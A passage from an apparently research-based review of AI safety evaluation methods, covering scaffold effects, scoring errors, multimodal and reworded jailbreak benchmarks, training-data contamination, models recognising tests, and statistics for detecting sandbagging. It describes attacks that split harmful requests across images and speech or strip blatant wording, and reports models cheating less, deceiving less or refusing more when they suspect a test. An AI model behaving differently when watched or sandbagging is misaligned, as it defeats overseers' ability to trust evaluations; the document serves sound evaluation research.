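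| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the models. GPT-5.2's figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4% to 67%. The options may not account for all of the recovery, because a worker that sees them can also infer what the original question was about, and the added instruction could have helped too.

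Longer reasoning probably did not cause the fall. When models reasoned step by step without splitting the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points on a similar set of questions, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

The format experiment can't explain the fall either, because removing the options raised scores on both BBQ and TruthfulQA. DeepSeek answered every open-ended BBQ question correctly, but under map-reduce its rate of biased answers to questions the passage doesn't answer rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. The model was still given the whole passage in the format experiment, whereas a map-reduce worker gets a new question, written by the model under test, that may no longer be about bias.

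### One scaffold, opposite effects on sycophancy

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce raised the average score by only 0.4 points, but individual models' scores changed much more. Starting from the same 500 questions, Opus fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

The way each model split the questions may have contributed. Gringras searched the smaller questions for mentions of the user's politics, values or opinions, and found at least one in 50.4% of cases for Opus and 25.8% for Llama 4. Llama 4 passed 35.8% of the time when it left out such mentions and 12.4% when it included them. Opus passed 46.0% and 18.7% of the time, respectively.

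If a worker never learns what the user believes, it can't flatter the user. Llama 4 may therefore have improved because the scaffold removed much of the pressure to agree, not because the model became better at resisting it. This is only a correlation, though. Models may mention a user's politics mainly on political questions, which could be harder to pass for other reasons.

### Keyword scoring against a model judge

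An earlier version of the study scored the XSTest and OR-Bench answers by searching for refusal phrases. When Gringras replaced this with the model judge, the two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 over 11,622 responses. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings:

- An apparent 28.6-point collapse in a measure of three-way agreement disappeared.
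- DeepSeek's apparent softening on borderline requests, a fall of 14.2 points, became a rise of 3.6.
- The share of map-reduce calls that seemed to leak information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.
- Three apparently distinct patterns of safety behaviour remained distinct only for clear-cut requests.

The fifth finding, that map-reduce makes models refuse fewer harmless requests, held up, at 15.3 points by keyword and 13.7 by judge.

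Gringras attributes the errors to long answers from scaffolds, which the keyword method misclassified as partial compliance. If so, the method's error rate depends on the scaffold, which would distort comparisons between scaffolds. The model judge seems more reliable, but its verdicts are open to dispute. Opus agreed with 94.7% of a sample of them, while GPT-5.2 reached a kappa of only 0.49 when it re-scored about 50 answers from the same test.

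Multiple-choice scoring can fail too. In a side experiment with commercial scaffolds, the scoring software searched for a standalone capital letter and mistook the "I" in "I can determine that..." for the chosen option. This produced a 48-point gap between two scaffolds, which shrank to 15 points after Gringras fixed the bug. In the same experiment, a formatting error left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts. No model chose "unknown", and the scaffolds appeared to have made every model severely biased. Gringras found both errors by reading the prompts and answers, after statistical checks had missed the first one.

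### How reliable is a combined safety score?

A company choosing between models might want to average the four tests into one safety score. That is useful only if the models would keep roughly the same positions on other tests and with other scaffolds. Gringras estimated this with a generalizability coefficient, G:

G = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the lasting differences between models. E is the variance in their averages that comes from the particular tests and scaffolds, for example because one model happens to do well on BBQ. A G of 1 would mean the choice of tests and scaffolds didn't matter, and a G of 0 would mean the averages reflected no lasting differences.

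The estimate was 0.251. V, the variance of the lasting differences between models, was about 0.00069, which implies that E, the error variance, was about 0.0021. The corresponding standard deviations were about 2.6 and 4.5 percentage points. Most of the inconsistency came from models doing well on some tests and badly on others.

The 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the combined score could be worthless or very good. The interval is wide mainly because the analysis covers only five models. Small changes to the data also moved the estimate. It rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy test and to 0.37 with the sixth model included, and it was zero before Gringras excluded faulty records.

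Gringras concludes that nobody should approve or reject a model based on this score, which is reasonable when its reliability is unknown. But the result doesn't show that combined safety scores are unreliable. Testing more models would narrow the interval, while adding tests and scaffolds should make the score more reliable. Gringras projects that twelve tests and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51, but that projection starts from the same uncertain estimate.

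### Bias questions in other words

Rewording the passage while keeping the options is a milder change. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Say It Another Way* with a method they call AUGMENT. Two language models rewrote BBQ passages by changing prepositions, substituting synonyms, making the English more formal, using African American English, or switching between active and passive voice. Automatic filters then checked that each rewrite followed the instructions, kept the meaning and sounded natural. If no rewrite passed, the original passage stayed in the test.

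The accuracy of nine open models changed by less than 2% of its original value when averaged over all the rewrites. Individual kinds of rewriting had larger effects that partly cancelled out. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose by 1.92% with formal English and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. For Gemma 3 12B, switching between active and passive voice lowered accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation.

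The small averages are less reassuring than they look, because a paraphrase can do little to lower the accuracy of a model that is already close to guessing. BBQ has three options, so guessing scores about 33%, and six of the nine models scored between 29% and 34% on the original questions. Only Gemma 3 12B, at 82%, was clearly good at the test.

Its largest change, 7.34%, is also hard to interpret because the filters worked worst for active and passive sentences. People who checked a sample judged only 43% of the active and passive rewrites that had passed the filter to be valid, so some of the change may come from faulty paraphrases.

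At least one accurate paraphrase changed Gemma's answer. In the original passage, a man carrying a briefcase and a man in a wheelchair "came into the lawyer's office". When asked who couldn't understand the discussion, Gemma correctly replied that it couldn't answer. When the paraphrase said that the office "was entered by two people", Gemma chose the man in the wheelchair.

### What follows for attack prompts

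These studies mostly measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests. None of them tested the same attack prompts with and without answer options, so a tester can't use the score differences between formats to correct an attack success rate. Removing the options raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others, so even the direction of the change is unpredictable.

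*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, comparing multiple-choice and open-ended versions of questions that test for hazardous knowledge. Two small models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they usually refused in open-ended form. Whether a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly also didn't predict whether it would refuse the open-ended version. The multiple-choice score therefore measured the models' knowledge, and testers also need open-ended questions to measure refusal. The difference between the formats was large, but the exact refusal rates are uncertain because the study covers a single benchmark and detected open-ended refusals by searching for phrases.

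Gringras's main study includes 125 unsafe requests. Under map-reduce, Llama 4's refusal rate on them fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, so it granted about 14 more. This worrying drop isn't visible in its average over all four tests, which rose by 0.9 points because gains on sycophancy and other questions outweighed the loss. The drop may have occurred because a harmful request can look harmless once a scaffold has split it into parts, but the study doesn't test that explanation. Testing it would require a larger set of harmful requests, with refusals reported separately from the other scores.

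## Harmful requests moved from text to images and speech

Splitting a harmful request across a picture, a recording and a line of text might hide the harm, as a scaffold may do by splitting a request into parts. The model also has to read the picture and follow the speech. If it can't, it may look safe only because it misunderstood the request, as can happen with translated probes.

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real safety from misunderstanding. They first released the benchmark in August 2025. The current version covers four Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and seven open models, all of which accept text, images, video and sound.

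### One request in 24 forms

The researchers took 972 harmful requests from five existing benchmarks, in eight categories such as fraud and hate speech. They wrote each request as text, picked out its key phrase and made 24 versions of it, for 23,328 prompts in all. Four versions use a single channel (text, image, video or speech). Eight combine text with one other channel, and twelve combine text with speech and either an image or a video.

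In the combined versions, the image or video illustrates the key phrase, shows it as written words, or both. A speech synthesiser reads the phrase aloud, with or without background noise. The text is an instruction to act on the content of the image, video or speech. A three-channel café probe might combine a picture of the words "fake review of the Bluebell Café", a voice reading them, and a written instruction to produce what both describe.

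Generated images and videos can easily lose part of the key phrase's meaning, so two AI models compared each one with its phrase. In the first round, both models accepted 80.6% of the images and 73.5% of the videos. The researchers regenerated the rest, and people decided the last 96 of 1,944 cases. For written words and speech, recognition software had to recover the phrase exactly, and the researchers adjusted the background noise until it could. These checks show that the content can be recovered, but some of the tested models may still fail to recover it.

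### Misunderstanding that looks like safety

Suppose a tester sends a model the same 100 requests in text and in speech. The model understands all 100 in text and answers 15 unsafely. In speech it understands only 60 and answers 12 unsafely. Among the requests the model understood, the rate of unsafe answers rises from 15% in text to 20% in speech. Across all 100 requests, the rate falls from 15% to 12%, which makes speech seem slightly safer.

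Zhang and colleagues dealt with this problem across languages by removing answers that showed signs of incomprehension. Pan and colleagues test comprehension directly by asking the model, in a separate, harmless question, to describe what it perceives. Five AI judges compare the description with the original request, and also decide whether the model's answer to that request was harmful and whether it was a refusal. The majority decides, and people review three-to-two splits. In a sample of 500 responses, the majority agreed with human annotators on comprehension 94.2% of the time and on harm 89.6% of the time.

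The conditional attack success rate is the share of understood requests that drew a harmful answer, which is 12/60, or 20%, in the example. The conditional refusal rate is the share of understood requests that the model refused. Pan and colleagues combine them:

Safety-score = (1 − attack success rate) × (1 + 0.5 × refusal rate) / 1.5

If the model in the example refused half of the 60 requests, its score would be 0.8 × 1.25 / 1.5, or 0.67. A model that gave no harmful answers and no explicit refusals would also score 0.67, so the attack success rate is easier to interpret.

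A separate consistency score is e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of a model's 24 Safety-scores. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives a consistency of 0.61.

Misunderstanding can also make a model treat a safe scenario as dangerous. In *MCBench*, Luong, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,196 pairs of safe and unsafe scenarios that combine sights and sounds. Models often focused too much on one worrying signal and raised false alarms about safe scenarios. Such a model would look careful in a test with only harmful requests, but adding matched harmless requests would expose the problem.

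### Why the understood requests can mislead

Counting only understood requests introduces a different problem, because those requests may not be typical. Short, blunt requests may be easier to follow in speech, and models may also be more or less likely to grant them. The table shows two ways the invented results could have come about.

| | Text, the 60 requests understood in speech | Text, the other 40 | Speech, the same 60 |
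|---|---|---|---|
| Speech has no effect on refusal | 12 unsafe (20%) | 3 unsafe (7.5%) | 12 unsafe (20%) |
| Speech doubles the unsafe rate | 6 unsafe (10%) | 9 unsafe (22.5%) | 12 unsafe (20%) |

Both rows give 15% in text and 20% among the understood requests in speech. In the top row, though, the whole increase comes from dropping 40 requests that the model usually handled safely. The tester can distinguish the two cases by comparing results for the same 60 requests in text and in speech.

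Even that comparison can't show what the model would have done with the other 40 if it had understood them. Its rate in speech would have been 12% if it had answered them all safely and 52% if it had answered them all unsafely. Reporting this range would show how much the result depends on comprehension, but Pan and colleagues don't report how many requests each model understood in each form, so nobody can calculate it. Their comprehension question may also remove some genuine refusals. A cautious model might decline to describe a harmful picture, and the judges could take this for a failure to understand it.

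In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in five languages, using recordings of human volunteers, and counted answers that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate, at 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because of a misunderstanding. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 2.6% and 1.2%. GPT-realtime-2's unsafe rate was still only about 1.2% among the requests it understood. But if it had understood the rest and answered one in six of them unsafely, its overall unsafe rate would have exceeded Flash-Lite's 2.6%.

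Testers can also introduce this kind of selection when they prepare recordings. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, discarded any synthetic clip in which speech-recognition software got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across the varieties of Chinese. The remaining clips are easier to understand, but they underrepresent the speech that models are most likely to mishear.

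Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, distinguish systems that transcribe speech before passing it to a language model from those that process the sound directly. With the first kind, a tester can correct the transcript before it goes to the language model. If the model refuses the corrected transcript but complied with the faulty one, the transcription error explains the difference. Systems that process sound directly have no transcript to correct, so the cause of a different response is harder to identify.

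### What changed across the forms

The table shows the average percentage of understood requests that drew a harmful answer from seven of Pan and colleagues' 11 models.

| Model | One channel | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 | 19.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9 | 20.5 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 26.9 | 33.5 | 37.9 |
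| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6 | 47.3 | 60.2 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3 | 57.8 | 64.9 |

All 11 models gave harmful answers more often with three channels than with one, but the size of the increase varied widely. The newer Gemini 3 Pro was slightly safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro with one channel, but its rate of harmful answers was more than twice as high with three. Gemini 3 Pro did worst on requests that combined a generated picture with noisy speech and text, giving harmful answers to 28.4% of those it understood. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on noisy speech with text, at 16.8%.

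Only Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni scored above 0.6 for both average safety and consistency. But Gemini 3 Pro's published Safety-scores don't match the formula. With three channels, its attack and refusal rates give about 0.64, while Pan and colleagues report 0.75. High consistency alone doesn't show that a model is safe. Unified-IO 2 had the highest consistency, 0.83, because it was about equally unsafe in every form.

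Pan and colleagues conclude that safety weakens as inputs become more complex. Their results for MiniCPM-o suggest that dividing the request between channels matters more than replacing text with pictures or sound. The model's rate was 15.6% for text alone and averaged 17.6% over all four single-channel forms, which implies an average of about 18% for image, video and speech alone. The rate was 62.3% when a written instruction accompanied an image of the harmful words, and 49.8% when speech replaced the image. This may be because the written instruction looks harmless by itself and the model gives it too much weight.

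Wang and colleagues' results for speech fit this explanation. They gave models the same harmful requests entirely in text or entirely in speech, and speech did little to reduce refusals. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the requests in English text and 92.1% in clear speech. But it disclosed secrets such as account numbers in 23.9% of cases in text and 77.7% in clear speech. Misunderstanding can't easily explain that increase, because a model has to recognize a spoken account number correctly before it can repeat it. A spoken version of a test may therefore be a reasonable substitute for the written one for measuring refusal of harmful requests, but a poor one for measuring protection of secrets.

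Savoldi and colleagues tested spoken requests in which a volunteer reads the harmful statement aloud and a written question follows. They compared these with text alone and, as a control, with the same text accompanied by silence or background noise. For four of the five open models, even the irrelevant recordings increased unsafe or borderline answers, and speech generally increased them further. A tester who compared only text and speech would attribute the whole increase to the spoken words, when part of it came from attaching any recording.

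### Safety training in one modality

If text and image versions of a probe expose the same weakness, training that fixes it in one should also help in the other. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OMNIGUARD* with a guardrail, a separate model that checks whether content is unsafe. They trained each version of the guardrail on three of four modalities and tested it on the fourth. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of unsafe content the guardrail catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

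| Modality tested | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The average over the four falls only from 77.5 to 75.8. (The published averages, 81.8 and 79.4, leave out audio.) Audio scores were slightly higher without audio training, apparently because the average for versions trained on audio includes the one trained without text. That version did worse on a test made by reading written prompts aloud, so training on written prompts seems to help a guardrail recognise the same kind of content in speech.

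The underlying model, Qwen2.5-Omni, could already process all four modalities, so some of its performance on the one left out of the safety training may not come from that training. In the main experiment, its F1 on images was only 56.3 before training, which suggests that training on other modalities did help. But a guardrail only has to recognise harm, while an assistant can recognise a harmful request and still grant it. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash identified 98.0% of the secrets in clear English speech as sensitive, yet disclosed 88.8% of them when asked.

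Pan and colleagues studied an assistant's own answers by giving MiniCPM-o safety training with existing data sets, including one of text alone (HH-Harmless) and one of images with text (SPA-VL). They used the same training method for both. The table shows the percentage of understood requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Safety training | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
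|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| Text | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
| Images with text | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

Training on text alone and training on images with text both helped with forms of harmful request that were absent from the training data. Neither included speech, but training on images with text helped much more with it. This would be expected if part of the weakness lies in handling harm outside the written instruction. The data sets also differ in content, so the images may not explain the whole advantage.

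A fix that works across several forms is still only indirect evidence that they share a weakness. Training might have made MiniCPM-o refuse anything that comes with a picture or a recording, and Omni-SafetyBench has no harmless requests to test for this. The average rates also don't show whether the same requests fail in each form. A tester could train a model on half of the requests in text, then check whether the remaining requests that improve in text are the same ones that improve in speech.

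### From paper to computer in PISA 2015

Moving school tests from paper to computers was a simpler change of medium. Students unfamiliar with computers could find every question harder, which would be a form of method bias. OECD's *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* describes how the organisers checked for this in 58 national centres before most countries switched.

Software assigned students to groups at random within each school. About 23% answered existing questions on paper, and a third answered the same questions on a computer. The rest received new questions. Random assignment should make the first two groups equally able on average, so a general difference in their scores can be attributed to the medium.

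Question difficulty on paper and on computer correlated at 0.94, and question discrimination correlated at 0.91. The organisers then compared three explanations of the remaining differences. In the simplest, the computer made every question harder or easier by the same amount. The second allowed a different shift for each question. The third added a separate ability, so that some students could cope with the computer better than others. The second fitted clearly better than the first, while the third improved the fit only slightly and produced almost identical student scores (correlation 0.999).

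The OECD concluded that both versions measured the same construct. It kept the questions with no significant shift as anchors and adjusted the difficulty of the others, most of which were harder on a computer.

The adjustment may not have worked equally well everywhere. John Jerrim, a professor who analysed the trial data for Germany, Ireland and Sweden, found that German students scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in science on a computer than on paper. Using only the questions that the organisers considered unaffected reduced the gap to about a fifth. The OECD replied, as quoted in Tes' *More doubts cast on reliability of Pisa scores*, that the trial had unrepresentative samples and was not designed for conclusions about individual countries.

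The third explanation probably applies to AI models, because they differ in how well they handle pictures and speech. If a new form changed only the difficulty of each request, the model that is better at refusing should still be safer in every form. But MiniCPM-o gave harmful answers less often than Qwen2.5-Omni 3B when requests used one channel (17.6% against 26.9%) and much more often when they used three (60.2% against 37.9%). Differences in which requests each model understood could explain part of this reversal, but a gap that large suggests the combined forms also test something besides the ability to refuse.

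Testers can check this more directly than PISA's organisers could, by giving every model every form of each request. *The TIMSS 2019 Item Equivalence Study* (Fishbein, Martin and colleagues, 2018) used a similar design when TIMSS moved to computers. The same students answered questions on paper and on computer, in an order that varied between students. Order doesn't matter for models if each form is tested in a separate conversation. Testers could compare the OECD's three explanations using only requests that all the models understood in every form, and report separately how many requests this excluded.

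## Probes that models have seen before or recognise as tests

A model may refuse a well-known probe because it has seen the probe before or recognises it as a test, and neither reason would apply to a real user's request. If the model complies with a rewritten version, the original can therefore be the misleading probe, though a tester may suspect that the rewrite changed the request.

Suppose the café probe has been online for three years and a model always refuses it. The model may have learned in training to refuse this particular probe, and might still write a fake review of a different café when asked just as bluntly. Or it may be reacting to the explicit statement "I have never eaten there", and would comply if the user only implied it. Or it may refuse because the request looks like a test, since few people who want a fake review would admit so openly that it was fake. In that case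 it might comply with the same words in a setting that looked real.

These causes can overlap. A model that recognises a famous probe may conclude from this that someone is testing it.

### Probes in the training data

A probe can be public without being in a model's training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared three public benchmarks with one collection of safety training text. Of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, 196 overlapped with the collection, including 185 exact matches. Only two of the 520 AdvBench prompts and three of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts overlapped.

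Many developers don't release their training data, so outsiders look for indirect signs that a model has seen a test's questions, such as scores that change when someone slightly alters them. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that a change in score does not confirm this, because the model may have learned only the test's format.

Another approach is to compare how models perform on public prompts and on new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this with ten guardrail models. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points.

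Contamination could explain Qwen3Guard's fall, but so could differences between the public and new prompts. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, which may be harder to detect. The public set also seems to have included several hundred harmless prompts, while all but ten of the new ones were harmful. A guardrail that rarely blocks anything would therefore do much better on the public set, even if it had seen neither set before.

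### Blatant wording

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that safety benchmarks rely too heavily on openly alarming phrases that real attackers would avoid, such as "without getting caught". They had a language model rewrite requests from three benchmarks to remove such phrases while keeping the harmful purpose, then sent both versions to ten models.

| Benchmark | Average attack success rate, original | Average attack success rate, rewritten |
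|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 4% | 88% |
| HarmBench | 11% | 79% |
| StrongREJECT | 4% | 88% |

These increases are very large, but the rewrites changed more than the wording. They also moved requests into invented settings such as a game world, and models may be more willing to discuss harm in fiction. The scoring differed too. For the original requests, the judge rated only how harmful the answer was. For the rewritten ones, it received a description of the original harmful purpose and assessed whether the answer served that purpose and would be practical in the real world. The practicality requirement can only lower the success rate, but describing the original purpose may raise it, because the judge may then see harm in an answer that otherwise looks like fiction.

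The study also can't separate the effects of blatant wording and familiarity, because all three benchmarks are public and models may have seen them. Golchin and Wetter developed their method on AdvBench and HarmBench and then tried it on StrongREJECT. This shows that the method works on other requests, but not how models would respond to equally blatant requests they had never seen.

The HarmBench results suggest that the original and rewritten requests rank models differently. GPT-4o tied for the lowest attack success rate on the originals, at 0.5%, and had the highest on the rewrites, at 89.0%. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two sets of rates is about −0.1. Some of the reordering may be noise, because the rates for the rewrites were all between 70.5% and 89.0%. Even so, a tester could not use the original scores to predict which models would best resist the rewrites.

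The original probes are also repetitive. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another request in the set, and they kept only 207 of the 520 for their experiment. A model that has learned to refuse one of these requests will probably refuse its near-copies too, so the full set provides less evidence than 520 distinct requests would.

### Suspicion of a test

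Recent models often consider whether they are in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs of one pre-release test whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

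Searching a model's written reasoning for such remarks may miss some cases. The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and can solve harder problems without writing out any steps.

How often a model suspects it is being tested does not show how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. cheema (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

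One way to measure the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that tempted models to cheat. After a line was added telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. A result for one model may therefore not hold for the next version.

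In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference on average. Telling it what the evaluation was for moved results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. All six models behaved less safely in the tests than in real use, so the tests understated their safety.

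In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 371 role-play prompts to resemble ordinary use. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by an average of about 25 percentage points, while refusals and honest answers each rose by about 13.

However, suspicion of a test may not be the reason. A classifier that scores how much a prompt resembles real use rated only 14.8% of the originals and 26.4% of the rewrites as realistic. At least one rewrite also changed the task. In the original, the model had to play an employee who spreads rumours about a rival, while in the rewrite, a user wanted advice on undermining a real colleague. Lying in character is part of a role-play, so an answer that counts as deceptive there may be harmless, and it would be sensible to refuse to help the user in the rewrite.

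Altering the model instead of the prompt has a similar problem. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified 5,000 neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote that it might be in a test. Holding those neurons at their normal level almost eliminated such remarks. In QwQ-32B, it also reduced refusals, even in answers that would not have mentioned a test. The written remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. Preserving the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal removed about half of the fall. A model that refuses less after this treatment may therefore have lost some of its ability to refuse, as well as its awareness of being tested.

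Testers can at least check whether a model can tell a rewritten probe from real use. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test scenarios for AI agents and found that none of the tested models could reliably tell the transcripts from records of real use. Xiong and colleagues' rewrites would probably have failed a check like this.

### Separating familiarity from rewriting

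To measure how much of the difference between results on original and rewritten public probes comes from the model's familiarity with the originals, the tester also needs unpublished probes of the same kind, rewritten in the same way. The invented results below show how often one model gave an unsafe answer in this two-by-two design.

| | Original wording | Rewritten | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
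| Published probes | 4% | 14% | 10 points |
| Unpublished probes | 11% | 15% | 4 points |

The model can't have learned the unpublished probes, so their 4-point increase must have another cause. The rewrites may be less blatant, look less like a test, or be harder to refuse. If rewriting has the same effect on published probes, it accounts for 4 points of their 10-point increase, and the remaining 6 are consistent with familiarity with the originals.

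That conclusion needs several assumptions:

- The two sets are alike in everything but publication, including how blatant they are. Young's new prompts would not meet this condition.
- The unpublished probes are really new to the model, with no close copies in its training data.
- Rewriting preserves the harmful intent equally often in both sets, and the judge is equally accurate for all four groups of answers.
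- Familiarity with a published probe does not carry over to its rewritten version. If it does, 6 points is an underestimate.
- Without familiarity, rewriting would add the same number of percentage points to both sets.

The last assumption matters because the two sets start from different failure rates. Rewriting multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer to an unpublished probe by about 1.4. The same multiplier would raise the failure rate on published probes from 4% to only 5.6%, leaving about 8 percentage points attributable to familiarity instead of 6. Both calculations suggest that familiarity matters, but the estimated size of its effect depends on whether the effect of rewriting is measured in percentage points or odds.

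The best way to make the published and unpublished sets alike is to write all the probes together and publish a random half. The tester then waits for models trained after publication. Models trained before publication serve as a control, because rewriting should change their results about equally on both halves. If it doesn't, something other than familiarity is causing the difference.

Even a sound design needs many probes. If a model answered each version once and its answers to the two versions of a probe were unrelated, the 95% interval for the 6-point estimate would run from about −3 to +15 points with 200 probes in each set, and from about +2 to +10 points with 800.

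The 6-point difference also doesn't show how familiarity affects the model. The model may have learned to refuse those particular requests, or it may recognise them as famous test questions and become more cautious. To separate these explanations, the tester could put both sets of requests in settings that the model can't distinguish from real use. If the difference remained, it would be unlikely that the model's suspicion of a test explained it.

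### Checking for unusual response patterns

When no unpublished probes are available, a model's pattern of answers may still suggest that it has seen some of the probes before. Person-fit statistics measure how well one test-taker's answers match what item response theory (IRT) predicts for someone of that ability. Testing organisations use them to look for cheating and careless answering. A student who gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong may have seen some of the answers.

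A common version is

l_z = (L − E) / S

L is the sum of the log probabilities that IRT gave to the actual results. E and S are the mean and standard deviation of L that IRT predicts for a test-taker of that ability. A strongly negative l_z means the pattern of results is improbable.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of three easy probes and a 10% chance of passing each of three hard ones. Each pattern below gives the model a score of three out of six.

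| Easy probes passed | Hard probes passed | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.9 |
| 0 | 3 | −7.3 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose factor analysis covered eight safety benchmarks, also tested whether l_z can detect sandbagging, or deliberately changing behaviour during a test. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for all 196 HarmBench requests, some only for the kind of harm they handled worst, and others only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the l_z threshold to flag 10% of 171 models that had received no such instruction.

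The check flagged at least 80% of the selective cases under every wording of the instruction. On average, it flagged 90% of models that were cautious about one kind of harm and 97% of those that responded to a trigger. It flagged only 35% of models that were cautious throughout, because their answers looked like those of a model with a higher refusal ability. Comparing each model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate flagged 84% of these.

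A false-positive rate of 10% is high if sandbagging is rare. If five of 100 models were sandbagging selectively and the check detected 80% of them, it would flag four of the five and about ten of the 95 others. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model, not proof that it is sandbagging. The models in this experiment were following an instruction, and a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might be harder to detect.

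A tester could apply the method to rewritten probes by mixing them with published originals in one test. A model that passed hard published probes but failed easy rewritten ones would get a low l_z, as we would expect if it had learned the published ones. But a low value could also come from a content filter that blocks one kind of harm, or from rewrites that this model misunderstands. The statistic also can't show whether a rewrite preserved the harmful intent.

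A normal l_z would not rule out memorisation of the original probes either. If most of the models used to estimate difficulty had trained on the published probes, those probes would appear easy, and a model that had memorised them would get a normal l_z. The tester would need difficulty estimates from models that had not seen the probes, such as models trained before publication, but those estimates may not apply to newer models.

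## Attack success rates compared across different sets of rewritten attacks

Testers usually measure the effect of rewriting by subtracting one attack success rate from another, but the difference describes the model only if the two rates are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

### What an attack success rate estimates

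They compare the problem to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise but not comparable. Statisticians call the quantity a researcher wants to know the estimand, and the figure calculated from the data an estimate. The trial's two survival figures are estimates of different estimands.

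An attack success rate is also an estimate of a quantity, which Chouldechova and colleagues define by the criteria for success, the distribution of harmful goals and the constraints on the attacker. Rewriting the café probe can change any of these.

| Part of the definition | Original test | A rewritten test that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | The answer is a usable fake review | The answer contains no refusal |
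| Distribution of goals | Fake reviews of cafés | Fake reviews of dentists |
| Attacker's constraints | One attempt | The best of five paraphrases |

For an attacker who gets one attempt at each goal, the true success rate is:

α = Pr[s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1]

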